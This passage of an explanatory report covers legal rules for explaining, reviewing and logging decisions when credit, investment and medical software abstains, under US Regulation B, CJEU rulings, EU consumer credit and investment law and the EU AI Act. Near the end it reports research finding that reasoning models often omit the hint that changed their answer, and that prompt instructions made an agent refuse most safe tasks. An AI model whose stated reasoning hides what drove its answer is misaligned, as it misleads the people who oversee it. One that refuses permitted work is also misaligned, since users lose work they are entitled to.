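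Refusals are harder to explain when a model uses unusual data. Suppose a model uses bank statements and gives lower scores to applicants whose balance falls close to zero before payday. The nearest box on the form is probably "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", but that reason would be false for a well-paid applicant who spends their whole salary each month. The lender should tick "Other" and describe the factor.

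In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders had to give accurate reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the sample checklist when its reasons did not fit.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 documents that the bureau withdrew that day and explains how consumers' lawyers can still use them in court.

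The duty still applies, although the bureau has withdrawn its explanation of it. The regulation has no exception for complex models, and Appendix C still contains the warning about the closest box. A lender that cannot find out why its model refused someone therefore has no obvious defence, though there is no longer a current bureau document applying the rule to AI.

### What changed in April 2026

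The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, made three main changes. It removed liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral policy harms one protected group much more than others without sufficient justification. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders offer credit to people who would otherwise not get it.

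The amendments do not change section 1002.9, so the duty to give reasons is unaffected. The new text also confirms that a lender who turns someone away from a special purpose programme must still notify them under that section.

The amendments do limit what an applicant can do with the reasons. Suppose the woman learns that a lender marked her down for a short period of residence, and that this factor excludes far more applicants of one ethnic group than of others. She could have challenged the factor for its effect under the old text, but now she would have to show that the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for ethnicity. She can still use the reasons to correct an error. A mortgage applicant may still be able to challenge a factor for its effect, because the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

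The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, and two groups of plaintiffs have challenged them. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in Washington did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and that written arguments continue until 12 January 2027. A second case began in Massachusetts in October, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026). Both cases concern the three changes, so a ruling either way should not affect the duty to give reasons.

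### When the application lacks information

Under Regulation B, a lender with enough data to decide an incomplete application may do so, but if it refuses, it may not give "incomplete application" as the reason. If the lender needs more data and the applicant could supply it, the lender may either refuse the application as incomplete or ask for the missing data.

This is close to the idea of a determinable case. In the earlier example of a lender with a 43% debt-to-income limit, the lender can refuse the applicant at 46% because of her debts, even without the missing debt statement. At 40%, the application is incomplete. A lender whose software stops at every empty field, without checking whether the field matters, may give the applicant at 46% a reason that the regulation forbids.

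The lender requests the missing item in a notice of incompleteness, which it must send within 30 days of receiving the application. Under section 1002.9(c), the notice must list the information the lender needs, set a reasonable deadline, and warn that the lender will not consider the application further without a reply.

Suppose an application arrives on 1 March without a payslip from the applicant's second job. The lender has until 31 March to send the notice, which asks for the payslip by 20 April. If the payslip arrives in time, the lender must decide and notify the applicant in the usual way. If nothing arrives, the lender can close the file without another letter. If the payslip arrives on 25 April, the lender may require a new application. If the lender asks for the payslip by telephone and the applicant does not provide it, the lender must still send the written notice within the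 original 30 days.

The regulation lets the lender choose between sending the notice and refusing the application outright, but the notice is much more useful to the applicant. It identifies the missing payslip and leaves time to send it, whereas a refusal with "Credit application incomplete" ticked may leave the applicant unsure which document was missing.

### Why "cannot decide" is not a reason

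Regulation B has no category for an application that the software could not decide. The lender has to put the application into one of the regulation's existing categories, and the right one depends on why the software could not decide.

| Why the software abstained | What the lender can do | Source of the reasons if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A missing or unreadable item could change the decision | Send a notice of incompleteness, or refuse the application as incomplete | The missing information |
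| A missing item could not change the decision | Decide on the known facts | The known facts, never the missing item |
| The score falls in a band between approval and refusal | Have an underwriter decide | Both the score and the underwriter's assessment |
| The model does not cover this kind of applicant | Have an underwriter decide | The underwriter's assessment |

The third row follows the CFPB's comment on the "gray band". If the score alone leads to the refusal, the reasons come only from the score. If the applicant passes the score and an underwriter then refuses, the reasons come only from what the underwriter reviewed. In the gray band, the applicant has failed neither stage outright, so the letter has to give reasons from both, ideally no more than four altogether. The system therefore needs to keep the scored factors even when it abstains, so that the lender can use them in the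 letter.

The last row is an inference from the same principle. The bank's software withheld the wedding photographer's score because her income was uneven, so she never failed a scoring stage. If the underwriter reads her tax returns and refuses the application, the reason might be that her winter income does not cover the payments. "Our system could not assess you" would describe the software rather than her application, and it resembles the references to internal policy that the regulation rules out.

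Even when the software abstains, the lender has 30 days to decide and notify the applicant once it has everything it normally considers. If the underwriter needs tax returns from the photographer, the lender can ask for them and treat the application as incomplete until they arrive. But if the file is complete and is left waiting for manual review, the lender will miss its deadline. Its underwriters must therefore have the capacity to review every extra case the software refers.

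Lenders must keep the application, the information they used and the letter they sent. For consumer loans, they must generally keep these for 25 months after notifying the applicant. This covers much of a decision record, but Regulation B does not list the model version among the items to keep, so a lender could prove what it told the woman with 54 points and still be unable to run the same model again.

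### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then at least demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

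A lender does not escape this rule merely because an employee signs the refusal. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument about its scores. It calculated the probability that people would repay, and banks decided whether to lend. When a woman whom a bank had refused asked for information about her score, SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision.

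In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled against SCHUFA's reading. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection, because if only the bank made a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

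The ruling depends on how people use a score, not on who formally decides. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU set no percentage, so it is unclear how often a bank must depart from a score before it no longer "draws strongly" on it. An underwriter who agrees with every score probably draws strongly on them, but one who regularly approves low-scoring applicants after reading their documents may not.

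### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must convey

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, the company told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her suggested very good credit standing, the opposite of the result the operator had acted on.

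An Austrian court held that this was not meaningful information about the logic of the decision, and a second court then had to determine what the company owed her. It appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, to check whether the company's account was true.

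The CJEU took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. This last point closely matches the position that the CFPB withdrew in May 2025.

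The judges suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. The US applicant with 54 points might be told, "With debts at 38% of income instead of 45%, you would have passed." She would learn the direction and size of the change she needs, neither of which a US lender has to disclose. The lender can produce such a statement without a reference group, but it has to choose which factor to vary, because six more points for payment history would have had the same effect.

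In a credit experiment by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, showing people the exact decision rule made them worse at noticing bad reasoning, which supports the judges' doubts about formulas. The experiment did not test statements of what would have changed the result, so it does not show that the CJEU's suggestion works better.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must match the real calculation, which the one given to CK apparently did not. The CJEU held that if the real assessment differed from the one disclosed to her, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the real one. However, a customer has little means of checking whether a short explanation is accurate, which is why the expert had asked for much more.

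The CJEU ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that a country may not make it a general rule to refuse access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An authority that has the formula could compare it with the explanation even if the customer never sees the formula, but only if somebody brings a complaint.

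Neither case involved a missing score. Although no ruling has confirmed it, the reasoning in SCHUFA would seem to apply if an agency returned "no score available" and a phone company refused everyone with that result, because the refusal would depend just as strongly on the agency's output.

### The EU's consumer credit rules from 20 November 2026

Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit removes much of the uncertainty about "draws strongly" for ordinary loans. It covers most consumer credit up to €100,000 but not mortgages, and member states must apply it from 20 November 2026. Its protections cover any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee such as a bank's underwriter makes the final decision.

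The consumer can request human intervention, which includes the right to receive a clear explanation of the assessment, express a point of view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. A lender that refuses an application must inform the consumer without delay and, if it used automated processing, mention the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a further right to an explanation for certain AI-based decisions.

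| | Regulation B (US) | GDPR after the two rulings | Consumer Credit Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Refusals by people or machines | Solely automated decisions, including scores on which another firm draws strongly | Credit assessments that involve automated processing |
| What the applicant can learn | The principal reasons, usually no more than four | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The logic, risks and effect of the automated processing |
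| Human review on request | No | Yes, if the decision rests on a contract or on consent | Yes |

A right to review does not guarantee a better decision. The compulsory reviews that the US Federal Housing Administration ended in 2016 seem to have added little, because the underwriters were mostly rechecking facts the algorithm already had. The consumer's right to express a point of view may be the most useful of the three, because the consumer can add new information, such as proof that a debt belongs to somebody else. This right works best if the consumer first receives an explanation specific enough to show which fact to dispute.

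Under the directive, a lender may also grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the obligations. If the software abstains, someone has to complete the assessment before the lender can approve the loan.

### Investment advice that a firm may not give

EU investment law goes further and makes abstention compulsory. Under the MiFID II directive, a firm that advises a client or manages a portfolio must judge whether an investment suits that client. It needs information on the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including the ability to bear losses) and objectives (including tolerance for risk). If the firm does not obtain the required information, Article 54(8) of Delegated Regulation 2017/565 bars it from recommending any investment service or product to the client. A 2021 amendment added clients' sustainability preferences to Article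 54 but kept this ban.

The difference from lending makes sense. US law pushes lenders towards a decision because a loan applicant who gets no answer may lose the chance to buy a car or a house. An investor who gets no recommendation usually still has the money, and could lose much of it by following a bad one.

Article 54 also applies to robo-advisers, software that recommends a portfolio from a client's answers to an online questionnaire. The firm remains fully responsible for the suitability assessment when software carries it out. It must take reasonable steps to ensure the client's information is reliable, including checking for consistency and obvious inaccuracies. The firm may rely on what the client says unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is clearly out of date, wrong or incomplete.

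Missing answers are easier to handle because the software can make a question compulsory, provided that it treats "prefer not to say" as no answer and does not fill gaps with default values. The information needed depends on the service, so a firm need not ask every client everything. An adviser built on a language model needs more care because it might treat a client who does not mention a loan as having none, much as models in the clinical tests did with unmentioned conditions.

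Contradictory answers are harder to detect, especially if the software adds up points. Suppose a questionnaire gives 1 to 5 points each for how long the client will invest, how large a loss the client could afford, and how the client feels about risk. A total between 7 and 11 leads to a balanced portfolio.

| | Investment period | Affordable loss | Attitude to risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
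| First client | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Second client | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The second client entered an investment period of ten years but also said that the money is the deposit for a house next year. These statements cannot both be true of the same €30,000. The total does not show the conflict, so the software recommends the same portfolio to both clients. If the portfolio lost 20%, the second client would be €6,000 short of the deposit.

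To catch this, the software has to compare the answers with each other before adding them up. Guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) suggest two remedies, which staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had already suggested in 2017. The questionnaire can alert clients to answers that appear inconsistent and invite them to reconsider, or the system can flag the answers for the firm to follow up. An alert to clients should identify the conflict without indicating which answer would lead to a recommendation. Otherwise a client in a hurry will change whichever answer removes the warning, much as a mortgage lender can adjust figures until the underwriting software approves the loan.

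Supervisors have found weaknesses in practice. In 2018 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published a review of seven automated portfolio managers and three automated advisers. Many of the portfolio managers had not properly evaluated clients' knowledge and experience, objectives and capacity for loss. In 2021 SEC examiners reported that nearly all the electronic advisers they had examined received deficiency letters. Some had based their advice on only a few data points about each client. ESMA reported more favourable findings the same year, but these covered investment firms in general, not only automated ones. National supervisors found that firms complied adequately with older suitability rules, including those on understanding their clients, and less well with newer ones, such as weighing the costs and benefits of switching investments.

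These reviews are several years old and mainly concern what firms asked and how they tested their systems. A more direct measure would be how often a platform stopped because an answer was missing or contradictory, and what the client did next. If a platform with thousands of clients had never stopped for this reason, that would be hard to reconcile with Article 54, since some clients are bound to misread a question.

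The ban also applies only to advice and portfolio management, so a client who gets no recommendation can often buy the same fund from the same firm without advice. The firm then checks only whether the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. If the client declines to answer, the firm can give a warning and carry out the order. For simpler products that the client asks for, the firm may not have to make this check.

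## The EU AI Act's rules on logs and human oversight

A supervisor who wants to know how often an advice platform stopped, or why a lender's software declined to score someone, needs a record made at the time. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will require many credit and medical systems to keep logs and to let people oversee them. The duties fall on providers, which develop a system and sell it or use it under their own name, and on deployers, which use a system in their work. A bank that builds its own credit model is both, while a hospital that buys an X-ray reader is only a deployer.

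### Two routes to high-risk

The rules on logs and oversight cover only high-risk systems. Credit scoring is high-risk under Article 6(2) because it is among the uses listed in Annex III. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, the list includes AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons. A model that scores the wedding photographer would therefore be high-risk, but one that scores only limited companies would not.

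Medical AI software usually qualifies as high-risk under Article 6(1). This article covers any AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess under the product laws listed in Annex I. EU medical device law requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so programs that read retinal photographs or mammograms will normally be high-risk. Annex III also lists a few medical uses as high-risk, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency.

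### The new dates and the position of medical devices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties, which were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later.

| | Credit scoring (Annex III) | Medical devices (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and oversight (Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26) | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
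| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | From 2 August 2026 on paper | None, unless Annex III also lists the use |
| Can the Commission limit duties that overlap with product law? | No | Yes, in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, gives the same two dates for creditworthiness assessment and medical devices. The position of medical devices was in dispute until May 2026. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* describes March amendments by the European Parliament that would have moved product laws to a section of Annex I with far fewer direct duties, but the final text moved only machinery. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) confirms that medical technologies remain subject to the high-risk requirements. The industry body had wanted those requirements implemented through device law alone.

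The EU may still reduce those requirements. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify which duties it will limit because product law already gives equivalent protection. It can limit the manufacturer's duties to build logging into a device and keep the logs, but not the hospital's duty under Article 26 to keep the logs it controls. If manufacturers no longer had to produce logs, hospitals could have none to keep. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the primary framework for medical AI.

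Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A hospital could therefore install an X-ray reader in 2029 without the new logging duties if the manufacturer had sold the first copy in 2027 and left the design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

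### What the system has to log

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor how it works. Recital 71 distinguishes these logs from the technical documentation, which covers a system's general capabilities and limits, as the documentation of a bank's credit model does.

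The Act lists minimum log entries for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). These systems must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

Credit and medical systems have no such list. The score, model version and threshold would help with monitoring, but Article 12 mentions none of them. A provider might argue that a log of errors and software updates is enough. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends more, including a log entry each time the model produces an output and unique identifiers for the data sets. Even that log would leave out the underwriter's reasons, because she forms them outside the software.

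Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Under both articles, the period must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that financial institutions meet the deployer's duties on monitoring and logs by following the governance rules in financial services law.

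Many errors surface only after the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs has passed. A woman whose mammogram was tagged as normal by software may learn of a cancer two years later, and a borrower may default in the fourth year of a mortgage. An appropriate period for keeping logs in both cases should therefore be several years, but the Act sets only the minimum.

### Oversight by people who know about automation bias

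Article 14 requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that people can oversee. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, they must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

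Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether it is enough to require awareness of automation bias instead of regulating the risk itself. They also criticise the Act for placing this duty mainly on providers, although the bias depends partly on the setting in which people work. For example, a provider can add an on-screen warning but cannot reduce an underwriter's daily caseload, which the bank sets.

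The experiment on respiratory failure supports their doubt, because clinicians missed treatments even though they knew what a deferral meant. The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently. They now have to take measures that support this understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

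A bank could measure automation bias by putting 50 old applications with recommendations known to be wrong into the underwriters' queue and counting how many of the errors they correct. Article 14 does not require this test, and a provider that sells to many banks could hardly run it for them.

### No duty to return "cannot decide"

None of these articles requires a credit or medical system to abstain. A provider could comply with a model that scores every application, as long as the instructions state its limits and a person can overrule it. The Act also doesn't prescribe a confidence threshold, a maximum coverage, or wording for a deferral message.

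A reviewer's power to overrule the software helps only when she notices that something is wrong. When the software abstains, she learns that it has no reliable answer, so leaving abstention optional removes a useful warning. But a general duty to abstain could do harm, for example in eye screening where few patients attend a second examination after the software abstains. A narrower rule could require providers to disclose whether a system can abstain, for what reasons, and how often it did so in testing.

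### Who can demand an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, such as a bank, of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient therefore has no right under this article if the AI system that reads their X-ray is high-risk only under Annex I.

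The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Borrowers with ordinary consumer loans have a similar right under the new credit directive, and the EU court rulings on credit scores cover some automated decisions. Article 86 could matter more for mortgages, which the directive excludes, when an underwriter uses a score but does not rely on it heavily. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must let people challenge a decision effectively.

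The starting date for this right is unclear. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment left the Act's general starting date unchanged. However, the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. The exemption for older systems may also cover this right, since the exemption refers to the whole Act.

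The text of Article 86 also does not settle whether a decision made after the software abstains rests on the software's output. If the software withholds a score and an underwriter refuses the loan after reading tax returns, the bank could say that the refusal did not rest on any output. The applicant could reply that "cannot decide" is an output and that her file went to the underwriter because of it.

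### A record of two deferred cases

Two proposals list what to store when software declines to act. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a trace for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. The trace contains the time, the blocked tool, the unmet condition, the user's message, the next step and its outcome. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), a preprint by a single author at a software company, lists the input identifier, model version, probabilities, threshold and final result. Neither list is a legal requirement, and neither includes what a human reviewer saw on the screen.

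The two invented records below combine the two lists and add the reviewer. One is an EU bank's record for the wedding photographer, and the other is for the man with a cough.

| Field | Deferred loan | Deferred chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Input version | Application as submitted on 4 September 2028, with 12 months of bank statements | First X-ray of 9 October 2028 |
| Model version | Default model 4.2 | Pneumonia model 7.0 |
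| Threshold | Lowest month's income at least 50% of the average | Score of at least 80 or at most 20 |
| Output | No score; lowest month is 33% of the average | No prediction; score of 72 stored but hidden |
| Reason for abstaining | Outside the intended use: irregular income | Uncertain between answers |
| What the person saw | "Cannot decide: income varies too much for this model. This is not a sign of high risk." | The X-ray and "No prediction for pneumonia. This does not mean that pneumonia is unlikely." |
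| Next step | Bank requested two years of tax returns, which arrived on 11 September | None |
| Who decided | Underwriter 17 | Physician 204 |
| When | 12 September, 15:20, after 25 minutes with the file | 9 October, 14:32, four minutes after the message |
| Decision and why | Refused: winter income does not cover the payments | No antibiotics: no fever, and the symptoms fit heart failure |

If the man returns two days later with severe pneumonia and asks whether a computer had cleared him, the record will show that it had not. It will also show that the physician decided within four minutes without ordering another test, which gives the hospital a specific decision to investigate.

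| Field | Question it answers after a complaint | What nobody can reconstruct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input version | Did the software have the right facts? | Whether an error was already in the file or entered it later |
| Model version and threshold | Would the same case get the same result again? | Whether the model, the rule or the case caused the result |
| Output and reason | Did the software advise against me, or abstain? | Whether it stopped deliberately or failed |
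| What the person saw | Could the software have influenced the decision? | Whether the reviewer followed an output or never received one |
| Next step | Did anyone ask for what was missing? | Whether the applicant had a chance to supply it |
| Who and when | Was the reviewer qualified, and did she take enough time? | Whether she studied the case or approved it in seconds |
| Decision and why | What did the decision rest on? | Her reasons at the time, as opposed to a later justification |

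Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian emphasise the distinction in the third row because, from outside, an agent that stops for a good reason looks the same as one that has crashed. The Aberdeen breast screening study had a similar problem with examinations that the AI had never read.

The hidden score is the most awkward item in the record. The hospital needs it to find out whether withholding predictions helps, by comparing the physicians' decisions with what the software would have advised. But the patient's lawyer could argue that the hospital had a score of 72 and kept it from the physician. The hospital could defend the omission more easily with a written policy explaining the threshold than by deleting the score.

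### Why a model's written reasoning is not enough

A language model can write a paragraph of reasoning with every answer, but that paragraph is also model output and may leave out what actually drove the answer. A "reason" field filled in with it, though easy to produce, may therefore be incomplete.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this with two language models. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Developers have since replaced both models, so the percentages may no longer hold, and planted hints are unlike anything in an ordinary loan file. But unlike the researchers, a bank that reads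 only the model's reasoning does not know what changed the answer.

A language model might estimate the photographer's income and write that it averaged twelve months of deposits from her bank statements, when it actually relied on a figure in her covering letter. An auditor could test this by removing the letter and running the model again, but only if the bank had stored the exact inputs and could still use the same model version. One rerun may not be enough, because the model's answers can vary. The bank should still keep the model's original explanation, because it may have influenced the underwriter who read it.

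A fixed rule gives a more reliable reason for an abstention. The photographer's bank knows why the software withheld her score, because an ordinary program compared 33% with 50% and stopped. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian similarly use a separate program to check whether an agent has the required information and permission before it acts, and to record the condition that failed.

The tests used 144 simulated tasks in personnel administration and IT operations. The program blocked 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous actions across seven models. Instructions in the prompt worked less predictably. They made GPT-4o so cautious that it completed only 1 of 24 safe tasks, compared with 19 without the instructions and 22 with the separate program. The tests measured whether agents stopped at the right time, but not whether the traces helped anyone investigate a mistake. None of the tasks involved lending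 or medical scans.

### Standards, privacy and cost

Technical standards could define what counts as an event, but they are late, and the EU gave this as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The Commission must also publish guidelines on several parts of the Act, including Articles 12, 14 and 26. Until standards or guidelines specify the log fields, two providers could keep very different logs and both claim to comply.

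Decision records also create a privacy risk because they combine a person's income or illness, the software's assessment and a named employee's judgement. The Act leaves EU data protection law in force, so a bank cannot use Article 12's logging requirement to justify keeping everything forever. The bank could restrict access, replace names with codes and delete each record once the period for complaints and checks has passed.

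Loan records are cheap to store, and medical images cost more. If each loan record is 50 kilobytes, 100,000 applications would need 5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Copies of 100,000 mammography examinations at 100 megabytes each would need 10 terabytes. A hospital can avoid making copies by storing a reference to its image archive and a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The archive must then keep the image for at least as long as the hospital keeps the record.

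Staff time may cost more than storage. If the software defers 20,000 of the 100,000 loans and an underwriter takes two minutes to write down her reasons for each, the work takes about 670 hours a year. Choosing from a menu of standard reasons would be faster, but a busy underwriter might tick the closest match even if it wasn't her actual reason.

### Finding errors in the records

Stored outputs can expose errors when someone compares them with what happened next, as researchers in Michigan did with Epic's sepsis model. Their study does not show that a legal duty to keep logs leads organisations to examine them.

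The photographer's bank could start by comparing the default rate of the deferred loans that its underwriters approved with that of similar loans the software had scored. The bank can record its reasons for refusing applicants, but it cannot tell from those records whether the refusals were right.
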